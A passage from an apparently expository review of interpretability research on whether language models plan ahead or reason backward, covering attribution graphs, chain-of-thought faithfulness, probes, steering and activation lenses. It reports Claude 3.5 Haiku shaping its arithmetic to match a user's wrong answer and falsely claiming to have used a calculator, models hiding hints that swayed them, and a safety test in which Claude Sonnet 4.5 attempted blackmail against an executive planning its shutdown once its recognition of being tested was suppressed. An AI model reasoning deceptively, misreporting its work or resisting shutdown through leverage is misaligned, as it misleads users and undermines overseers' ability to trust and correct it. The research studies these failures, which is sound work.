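The attribution graph suggests that Haiku took this second route. The graph contained features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", a group labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", and a group that promotes "8" as the next token. The 4 came from the user's message. The "5" features drew on both the 5 in the question and the phrase "Multiplying this by 5", which Haiku had already written.

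The "4 / 5 → 0.8" group resembles the features that Lindsey and colleagues found when Haiku adds two numbers, which work like entries in a memorised table. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one such feature matches a 6 and a 9 to a sum ending in 5, while a separate route estimates that the sum is near 92. Combining the two results gives 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got this answer, its output described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

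That explanation is wrong too, but the model did the addition forward, from the numbers to their sum. A mismatch between what a model writes and what it computes therefore doesn't by itself show backward reasoning. In the cosine problem, the user's answer also helped determine a step that was supposed to lead to that answer.

### Suppressing the features and changing the hint

To test the graph, the researchers inhibited each group of features in Haiku itself. Inhibiting any group weakened the groups after it in the graph. Inhibiting the "4 / 5 → 0.8" group or the group that promotes "8" made a response beginning with "8" less likely. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8.

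These results support the route in the graph, but like the tests on "rabbit", they have the weakness of relying on strong suppression. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also ran a test that needs no artificial activations, in which they changed the answer the user claimed to have found. Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the answer the user gave, although the cosine of 23423 was the same every time.

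Changing the hint does not by itself rule out that Haiku might have written any plausible cosine and then copied the user's answer at the end, whether or not the multiplication worked. The inhibition tests changed the cosine, which makes this explanation unlikely for the original prompt. Together, the two kinds of test are good evidence that the user's answer shaped the intermediate step as well as the conclusion.

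### The same number from a real calculation

Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a problem in which Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The answer is also 0.8, so the written step looks the same, but the graph showed Haiku calculating the square root of 64.

The user also suggested an answer in this prompt, and the researchers varied it in the same way. Haiku always calculated the square root of 64 as 8 and ended with the correct answer, though with some second-guessing. A suggested answer is therefore not enough to make Haiku work backward.

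The obvious difference is that Haiku can find this square root but not the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku may use unfaithful reasoning when a question is too hard for it. Written reasoning is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The explanation is plausible, but one easy problem and one impossible one can't show how the change happens. Giving Haiku increasingly difficult problems, each with a wrong hint, would show whether it switches to unfaithful reasoning at the point where its own calculation becomes unreliable.

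In a third problem, Haiku had to find cos(23423) with no suggested answer. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it could not have done, and the graph contained no evidence of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making claims without regard for the truth.

The researchers can't rule out some calculation that the graph missed. Haiku might, for example, favour certain digits because cosines tend to lie near 1 or −1. About 29% of all angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, although those values make up only a tenth of the possible range. Such a guess would be better than a random one, but it would not be backward chaining, because Haiku had no answer to work back from.

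### Why Haiku uses the hint

The graph does not explain why Haiku attends to the user's answer, because the method takes attention weights as given. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for using hints may be involved, but they found no such mechanism in the graph.

This gap limits what the case can show about motives. The researchers call Haiku's behaviour motivated reasoning, meaning that it tailored its steps to arrive at the user's answer. The graph supports the claim that it tailored the steps, since it shows the 4 and the 5 producing 0.8. But the attention heads might retrieve the 4 because Haiku favours agreement with the user, or only because a number has to come next and can be worked out from the result in the text. These explanations predict different behaviour if, for instance, the user presents the 4 as a friend's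 mistake. The later method from Kamath and colleagues could also help show which features draw the heads to the hint.

Lindsey and colleagues add that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor looking for hidden reasoning in an ordinary transcript would have no such guess and might not know which token to trace.

### How far the arithmetic fits the definition

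The cosine case fits the definition of backward chaining because Haiku started from a conclusion, the user's 4, and worked out what would have to come before it. Unlike "Austin" on the Dallas prompt, 0.8 also depended on what would follow it. Haiku wrote that number only because multiplying it by 5 would give 4.

Haiku took only one step back, though, using two numbers that were already in the text, while the small transformer trained on trees climbed as many as five edges from its goal. Haiku also left out the check that a rule-based program would make. MYCIN tried to find out whether a condition held, and counted a negative result against the hypothesis. Haiku wrote the value that the conclusion required as if it had found it, so the multiplication that follows does not support the user's answer.

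Whether this case also counts as planning depends on the definition. Nainani and colleagues would probably label it "can't say", because the 4 appears in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen require the same representation to cause both the later token and the words that prepare for it. The inhibition tests address the preparatory words, but Haiku could produce the final 4 by ordinary multiplication once it has written 0.8.

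Researchers could separate these possibilities by forcing Haiku to write 0.6 as the cosine and letting it continue. If it then wrote 3, the earlier representation of 4 would have affected the ending only through the cosine. If it still wrote 4, or went back to correct the 0.6, the user's answer would also be affecting the ending by another route. The couplet is better evidence that a model can form a target by itself, because the user supplied the 4 but not "rabbit".

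### From symptoms to a further question

For the diagnosis, Lindsey and colleagues described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly elevated liver enzymes. They asked Haiku to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances", and the next most likely was "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, which the prompt never mentions.

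Preeclampsia features were nevertheless active inside Haiku. Some of them respond most strongly to the word itself, others to descriptions of its symptoms, and others to any discussion of the condition. The researchers grouped them together and traced what fed into the group and what it affected:

1. Features for the patient's condition activated the preeclampsia group. Pregnancy contributed most and blood pressure came next, while the other symptoms added less.
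2. At the same time, features for a rival diagnosis became active. These represented disorders of the biliary system, which includes the gallbladder and bile ducts.
3. The preeclampsia group activated features for further symptoms of the disease, including problems with vision and protein in the urine.

When the researchers inhibited the group of preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off. Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder inflammation and similar disorders. As with "rabbit" and "habit", another candidate replaced the leading one when the researchers suppressed it.

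Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that the route through preeclampsia in this graph mirrors how the disease and its symptoms are connected. If Haiku were only repeating medical phrases, the edges would run straight from the symptoms in the prompt to "visual disturbances". They conclude that the graph can justify a doctor's trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of case, but no wider trust, because the connections are specific to one disease.

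One prompt may not be enough to support even that conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues chose textbook symptoms with a clear candidate diagnosis, and they warn that the simplified graph leaves out many active medical features, some of which seem less relevant. On similar prompts, they found several heuristics working in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. For a woman with a sudden severe headache after exercise, Haiku suggested asking about neck stiffness. Features for bleeding around the brain, a sensible concern, supported that answer. Features for symptoms of meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not particularly likely.

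### Whether the diagnosis runs backward

Lindsey and colleagues use the term "backward chaining" for the cosine example and for the poem, where "rabbit" shaped the words before it, but not for the diagnosis. The diagnosis graph runs from the facts in the prompt to a disease and then to another symptom, which looks more like the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

But the second half of that route also resembles the rule-based program, which started from a suspected disease and prompted for missing evidence. With the rules given earlier, the program would even prompt for Haiku's second choice, protein in the urine. A program that chains backward selects protein because the answer would count for or against preeclampsia, whereas Haiku might infer the disease and then recall one of its typical symptoms, as it recalls the capital of Texas.

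Recall would be enough to explain the results. A model that only recalled symptoms of the leading diagnosis would produce visual disturbances for preeclampsia and decreased appetite for a biliary disorder. The prompt asks for one "other" symptom, so this model would also tend to avoid those already listed.

Choosing a question for its value as evidence would require more than this, because that value also depends on the rival diseases. In an invented example, visual disturbances occur in 30% of patients with preeclampsia and 1% of those with a biliary disorder. A "yes" then multiplies the odds of preeclampsia over the biliary disorder by 30. If the rival were migraine, which also disturbs vision, a "yes" would change the odds much less, and a question about protein in the urine would be better.

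Researchers could test this by leaving the preeclampsia features alone and replacing the biliary features with features for migraine. Haiku's answer should shift from visual disturbances towards proteinuria if it is choosing evidence that distinguishes between the two diagnoses, but stay much the same if it is recalling typical symptoms of the leading diagnosis.

The simplest account of this case is that Haiku inferred a cause and then recalled its symptoms. Haiku later wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, but this doesn't show that it had planned to write the word, because asking about vision is sensible whether or not the explanation names the disease.

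### An unclear case of chest pain

Another medical prompt comes closer to a choice between rival diseases, but its graph is much harder to read. The prompt describes a 45-year-old man who had become tired and short of breath over a month and whose ankles were swollen by evening. Haiku generated one question, which was whether he had chest pain.

Three groups of features supported this answer. One represented heart failure, another acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) and its chest pain, and the third cardiovascular symptoms in general. The heart failure features received input from the swollen ankles and the shortness of breath. The features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from the listed symptoms, so the graph doesn't explain why they were active.

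Asking about chest pain helps distinguish the two conditions, because acute coronary syndrome is more likely to cause severe chest pain than heart failure is. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether Haiku had compared the conditions' symptoms, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced its choice. A general association between heart complaints and chest pain could produce the same answer without any comparison.

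Haiku gave good reasons for the question, writing that chest pain could indicate several serious conditions, including acute coronary syndrome, and that the answer would change how urgent the case is. But it wrote these reasons after choosing the question, so they may not be why it asked. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether a graph can show a model choosing a question that distinguishes between two diagnoses that are about equally likely.

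### Later work

In a review written with researchers from other organizations, Lindsey and colleagues describe several replications of their graph results on small open models. In Gemma-2 2B, for example, the Dallas question again activated Texas features and then features that promote "Austin", alongside a direct shortcut. Other graphs cover opposites in French and a test in which GPT-2 must name a later year. These results support the general method, but none of the tasks requires a model to work back from a suggested answer. According to the review, behaviour in such small models is also often less interesting than in Haiku.

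Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied the effect of hints with simpler tools. They gave models from several families multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and wrote reasoning that defended it without mentioning the hint. Probes could predict this from the activations before the model wrote any reasoning. This makes it less likely that motivated reasoning is limited to Haiku or to one cosine problem. But the probes may detect only that the model is inclined to accept the hint, while the graph for the cosine problem showed how a hint led to a particular number.

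A model may also have a target answer without being given a hint. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues asked whether unfaithful reasoning leaves a general signature that software could detect. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector based on circuit tracing. Tracing every token of a long answer would take too much computation, so the detector selects a few in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what came next. It traces a small graph for each sentence and compares the sequence of graphs with a representation of the written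 reasoning. The detector treats a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness.

Shen and colleagues report better results than earlier detectors on four datasets. However, the detector's score doesn't distinguish between kinds of unfaithfulness. Haiku's invented calculator result and its division of 4 by 5 might both score highly, although Haiku worked backward from an answer only in the division. The comparison is also less direct than it sounds, because the detector represents the written reasoning by averaging the model's activations over each sentence. Researchers would still have to trace the step in question and change the answer it was meant to reach to establish that a flagged answer involved backward chaining.

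## Answers settled before the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of thought, often hundreds of tokens or more. If such a model already has its answer when it starts reasoning, and that answer shapes the reasoning, it is planning much further ahead than the seven words from the line break to "rabbit". It would also be doing what Haiku did in the cosine problem, where Haiku worked back one step from the user's answer, but over a longer stretch of reasoning.

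### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models towards one option on multiple-choice questions. In one version, they made (A) the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt. Models often switched to the favoured option and wrote reasoning that defended it without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 tasks, such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

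In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer in the prompts of reasoning models and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned them. The rate at which it did was often below 20%. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often six kinds of hint changed the answers of 12 reasoning models. On average, a hint moved the answer to the hinted option in 20% of cases for MiniMax-M2.5, the least susceptible model, and 45% for Qwen3.5-27B, the most susceptible.

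Maar and colleagues interpret the work on hints as evidence of planning, arguing that a model that defends a suggested answer must represent it before the reasoning starts, and that the reasoning then leads up to it. But the hint stays in the prompt, so attention heads can read it at any later token, just as they can read the cue word throughout the second line of a couplet. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes two other possibilities. A hint might produce a badly flawed argument, or it might slightly bias many sentences, in which case the model need not have settled on an answer at the start. To distinguish these, the paper proposes restarting the reasoning at different points and measuring how the probability of the hinted answer changes.

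### Three explanations for an early answer

Researchers can avoid the problem of a visible hint by looking for the model's own answer in its activations. If a probe finds that answer before the reasoning begins, there are three possible explanations:

- The model has committed to an answer, and the text only justifies it.
- The model has a first guess, which the text may confirm or overturn.
- The model has not chosen yet, and the probe reads something about the question, such as its difficulty or which option looks likeliest.

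If the model has already settled on an answer, changing the written reasoning should not change it, whereas good counterarguments should change a first guess. If the probe only detects a property of the question that the model doesn't use, steering along the probe's direction should have no more effect than adding a random vector.

### Probing and steering before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues asked five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions with two possible answers. One task was to say whether a sentence contained an anachronism. For each task, they built a "yes" minus "no" vector from activations just before the reasoning, in the same way as the rhyme-steering vectors. They used it as a probe and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

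| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87% | 88% | 0.999 |
| Social acceptability | 90% | 89% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports statements | 78% | 89% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65% | 90% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. This suggests that the model can often answer the easier questions immediately but works out some of the harder ones in its written reasoning. A high AUC could also come from the probe detecting features of the question instead of the model's answer. The model was usually right, so a probe that detected how odd a sentence was would predict most of its answers.

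To test whether the direction affects the answer, the researchers added it to the activations at every token after the prompt. In every model and task, this changed more answers than adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length. When steered towards a wrong answer, models sometimes invented a fact to support it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Sometimes the facts were right but the conclusion didn't follow. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

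The invented facts suggest that an answer the model already represents can shape the reasoning written before it, as backward planning requires. But the steering continued through the final answer, so it may also have changed that answer directly. In a random sample of 200 changed answers, an AI judge found that the reasoning in 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

Cox and colleagues also altered the reasoning without steering. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach the same answer without it. But replacing it with reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer changed 52% to 78% of answers on the anachronism task, where the probes were almost perfect. The early answers on that task were therefore closer to first guesses than to commitments.

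The results for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, were weaker. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may work out more of the answer in their written reasoning, but the steering method may also not suit this model.

### Easy and hard questions in reasoning models

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard multiple-choice questions. The easy ones, from MMLU-Redux, mostly test recall, and the hard ones, from GPQA-Diamond, are graduate-level science questions. At many points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They trained a probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far, made the model answer immediately, and had another model judge from the text alone whether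 the reasoning had indicated an answer.

On easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the text indicated a choice. On hard questions, they started much lower and improved gradually, as did the predictions from the text. Averaged over all positions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time on easy questions and 68% on hard ones. A control probe trained on random labels scored 28% on easy questions, about chance.

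The researchers also compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the text-based accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes differed by 0.42 on easy questions and 0.01 on hard ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, they differed by 0.44 and 0.23, so even on hard questions its text was a less complete guide to its answer than DeepSeek-R1's was.

In 215 of 522 easy responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the start and never fell below that level. In one of these responses, about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. The model may have committed to an answer before writing its reasoning, but it may also have started with a correct guess that the reasoning did not change.

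A model can still change its answer after the probe becomes highly confident. On one question about Python, the probe became 90% confident in the answer that would be correct in Python 2. The model then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Such changes were about half as common per step in the 215 responses where the probe was consistently confident as in the others. They were therefore not merely decorative, although their timing did not reliably match shifts in the probe's confidence.

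Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models to answer after every sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer throughout on 59% of multiple-choice questions, but on only 19% of mathematics problems with numeric answers. For GPT-OSS 20B at high reasoning effort, the figures were 56% and 10%. Part of the gap may come from the format, because a guess among four options is more likely to match the final answer by luck than a guessed number is.

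After its forced answer last changed, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 555 more tokens on multiple-choice questions and 847 on numeric ones. Some of this text may have been a check that could have changed the answer if it had revealed a mistake.

### Where the answer settles when reasoning helps

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only responses in which reasoning clearly helped, excluding questions the model answered correctly without it and cases where it added less than 0.5 to the model's confidence. They too made the model answer after each sentence. In GPT-OSS 20B, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, with the largest increase typically 4.6 times the next largest. Before that sentence, the model often gave one or more other answers with high confidence and later dropped them, as one would expect if they were first guesses.

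The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the dataset. Scalena and colleagues conclude that how early the answer settles depends more on model family than on difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a large effect. The exclusions may explain some of this disagreement, because they removed many of the questions a model can answer immediately.

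The researchers then altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems, either up to the jump or after it, and forced a new answer:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered up to the jump | Answer unchanged, altered after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the later text also affects the answers, since altering half of its numbers changed 28% of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the later text, the model could still read the correct earlier reasoning, but when they altered the earlier text, they removed everything after it.

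*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such tests. When Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had to stop early on school mathematics problems, they could rarely give the final answer, and their accuracy rose as they wrote more steps. When given a completed solution, the same models tended to copy the stated answer without retracing the steps. A model may therefore keep its answer after someone corrupts the steps, even if it needed to write those steps to find the answer.

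### Decisions to use a tool

A reasoning model may also settle early on an action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool (a program such as a search function). Before the first reasoning token, the probes had an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUC dropped early in the reasoning, at about the 5% point, and was close to 1 by the end. The probes' early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

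The early predictions may partly reflect the requests themselves. One benchmark mixes requests that the available tools can meet with requests that none of them can, so a probe could predict accurately by detecting the mismatch before the model had decided anything.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the steering results. At the highest strength, steering changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction, while a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. For example, Qwen3-4B had no tool for playing music and normally declined the request "play baby Shark". When steered towards calling a tool, it set the volume to 100, and its reasoning presented this as the correct action.

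As in the experiments by Cox and colleagues, the steering continued while the model wrote, so the result doesn't show that a decision made before the reasoning would have lasted without further intervention. Patching only the activations just before the reasoning would be closer to patching the line break. If that changed both the reasoning and the decision, it would be much better evidence of a plan.

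### Difficulty and the likeliest option

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested whether probes applied early in reasoning detect only problem difficulty. Even when difficulty was balanced, its probes could predict the quality of a solution from the first few reasoning tokens. But a model can contain a signal of likely success without representing a particular answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) therefore tracks when the model's preference for its eventual answer becomes stable, whether or not that answer is correct. It does not claim that this preference controls the final answer.

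A probe might only be detecting which option seems most likely to be correct, and this is harder to rule out. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that models from three families record how correct each option seems just after reading it. A probe could use these ratings to predict the final answer before the model has chosen. If the model uses the ratings to choose, they might also be its first guess. Deleting or swapping them before the reasoning starts would help distinguish these possibilities.

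### Written reasoning as a record

Most of these results are consistent with the model making a first guess, which it keeps on easy questions and often revises on hard ones. The model may commit to its first guess on some easy questions, but no experiment here changed only that guess and followed its effect through the reasoning.

A derivation written after the model has settled on an answer can be valid without showing how the model reached that answer. On hard problems, the text written before the answer settles is a better record of how the model reached it, because stopping the model earlier or corrupting that text often changes the answer. Even there, the hint experiments show that the reasoning can leave out something that influenced the result.

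## Reading planned words in later Claude models

In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation from its production models into words, without probes or attribution graphs. One produces a ranked list of single tokens, and the other produces a short description. Anthropic's researchers tried both on rhyming couplets, using Claude models newer than 3.5 Haiku.

### The Jacobian lens

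Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured which words an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later. A tiny change to the activation at one position spreads through the remaining layers. It alters the final activation at that position and, through attention, at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, in which each entry gives how much one number in a final activation moves when one number in the earlier activation moves slightly. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses an average of many such tables:

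J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at position t after layer ℓ, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words that the model may write further on. An activation's effect on any one prompt depends partly on what that prompt calls for, and averaging isolates its usual effect. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

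lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) h))

The product J(ℓ) h estimates what the activation contributes to the final layer. The model's own output steps then turn this estimate into token probabilities: norm rescales the vector, the matrix W gives every token a score, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Leaving out J(ℓ) gives the logit lens, the simpler method that Yang and colleagues used to look for "Stevie".

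The researchers compared lenses on six sets of prompts, including one of couplets. For each prompt, they knew in advance which unwritten word to look for. The J-lens found the word more reliably than the logit lens on every set, and by a substantial margin on the couplets. A third method, the tuned lens, found almost none of the planned rhymes. It is trained to match the model's next-token prediction, and where the researchers read the couplets, the next token was a line break. In roughly the first third of the layers, even the J-lens produces mostly noise.

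### Swapping "fight" for "light"

The lens also provides a vector for each token, pointing in the direction that makes the model more likely to write that token. Gurnee and colleagues used these vectors to change a planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the first line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line.

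They then swapped the amounts of the "fight" and "light" vectors in the activations and left everything else the same. For example, an activation with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" would now have 1 of "fight" and 5 of "light". The word after "Prepared to face the" changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "light".

Both words rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the specific word but not the rhyme family. Maar and colleagues had little success with such changes in Gemma2 9B. The swap is also gentler than the negative multiples used on 3.5 Haiku, because it only exchanges amounts already in the activation.

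This example is weaker evidence of planning far ahead than the carrot couplet. The researchers made the swap at every token position, so it doesn't show that the line break held the plan. Only the last two words changed, and because "morning" often goes with "light", a stronger "light" vector could have produced it by association. A stricter test would make the swap only at the start of the line and let the model write the whole line. A single example also doesn't show how often such swaps succeed in verse.

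Another experiment supports the idea that a model can hold back a word until the right place to write it. The researchers added the vector for "lightning" throughout a user's message that asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought. Claude did not write "lightning" until the point in its reply where the answer belonged. Across 100 concepts, it reported the injected one in most trials. A model that plans a rhyme must hold back a word in the same way, although in this experiment the researchers supplied the word.

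### From eight legs to six

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Like Texas in the Dallas circuit, the spider is an intermediate step towards the next token, so this is multi-hop reasoning, not planning. But the researchers tested this kind of reasoning on many more prompts than they used for the couplet, which helps show whether the lens finds directions that the model uses.

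On 50 two-hop prompts, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few prompts, each rate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, and the difference between the models may be due to chance.

Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the answer. If the animal swap had worked only because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

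A further control tested whether any direction that represents the animal would do. For each unwritten word, the researchers built a second vector without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the word in different ways. They split this vector into a part that 25 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance. They then made swaps on 90 prompts:

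| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The lens's own vectors | 60% |
| The lens part of the second vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

The small lens part therefore produces most of the effect, and the remainder works mainly by changing the lens directions in later layers. This is good evidence that Claude's answers depend on the directions the lens finds. The lens is less reliable for some kinds of words. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and the failures were mostly cases where the original word was weak in the activations before the swap.

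### Suppressing the lens directions

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that a few lens vectors can reproduce. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. To find which abilities depend on it, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that the model was likely to write next, so that the test would affect its internal reasoning more than its output.

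Removing the directions over the widest range of layers cut Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop prompts from almost perfect to near zero. Its sonnet-writing scores fell well below those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5, but its performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, which suggests that written steps can replace some of what the J-space holds.

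The sonnet result fits the idea that planned rhymes pass through the J-space, but is weak evidence for it. A sonnet also needs a subject and a sustained train of thought, and losing either would lower its score. The same treatment hurt translation and summarisation, which require no rhyme. A more direct test would count how many lines still rhyme and check whether the words before each rhyme still suit it.

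*Global workspace*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, simplifies the results when it says the altered model lost its "higher-order cognitive functions" but could still recall simple facts. The model's scores also fell on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test in which it has to supply the answer itself.

### Words in the lens that the model has not planned

A later word can appear in the lens before the model has chosen it. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a list of animals, the lens showed "whale" and "ocean" after the single word "shark". With lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared in the lens within the first few items, including words Claude had not yet read. Similarly, "fight" in the lens after "night" might be one of many rhyming words that together represent a rhyme family. If swapping the word changes the line, that is much better evidence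 of a plan than the word's rank in the lens.

The ranking also doesn't separate what a model intends from what it has noticed. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an office assistant and reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and "threatening" before the model replied, yet the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that the model recognised a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. "Leverage" could represent an option the model was considering or just describe the emails accurately.

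Some early words look more like preparation for a reply. The researchers wrote nine messages in which a user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help. A base model and its chat-trained version both answered with condolences, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the chat-trained version while it was still reading the message. Chat training may lead a model to prepare its reply earlier, or to react more strongly to sad news. Swapping those words before the reply begins would help distinguish these explanations.

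Other plans may never appear in the lens because it has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and a plan for a sound or sentence structure has no vector of its own. Gurnee and colleagues partly solved the problem with multi-token words by making the template lens, which has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words, built from passages that lead up to the word without using it. This lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it sometimes skipped the intermediate step and showed the answer too early.

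Routine preparation may bypass the J-space. When Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping one number's vector for another's did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same kind of swap changed the answer. If a model chose its rhymes as automatically as its line breaks, the lens might not show them.

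### Descriptions that another model can turn back into activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the limit of single words by training two copies of the model they want to read. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

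L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. The score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²), where h̄ is the mean activation. It is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the mean and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

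This objective doesn't require readable text, and early attempts sometimes produced gibberish, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. To get these summaries, they asked Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" in order to predict the next words. The verbaliser therefore learned from the start to describe what might come next, whether or not the activation contained a plan.

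### "Rabbit" in Claude Opus 4.6

The researchers returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and also mentioned "habit". *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's public summary, presents this as showing that Opus 4.6 plans the rhyme. The description alone can't establish that, because the verbaliser is a copy of a model that can write verse. The verbaliser might produce "rabbit" on its own from an activation that recorded only a carrot, the sound of "grab it" and an unfinished couplet.

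An intervention provides better evidence. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two activations, Δ. At the line break only, they replaced the original activation h with

h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

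This shows that the line break in a newer Claude model can influence a word that comes much later, which swapping "fight" and "light" did not show. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of only about 50%, and some of the lines were barely coherent. The successful example they printed gives little sign of backward planning, since "ferocious" suits a mouse no better than "starving" does. The edited description also contained "mouse", so the edit may have made that word more likely in general.

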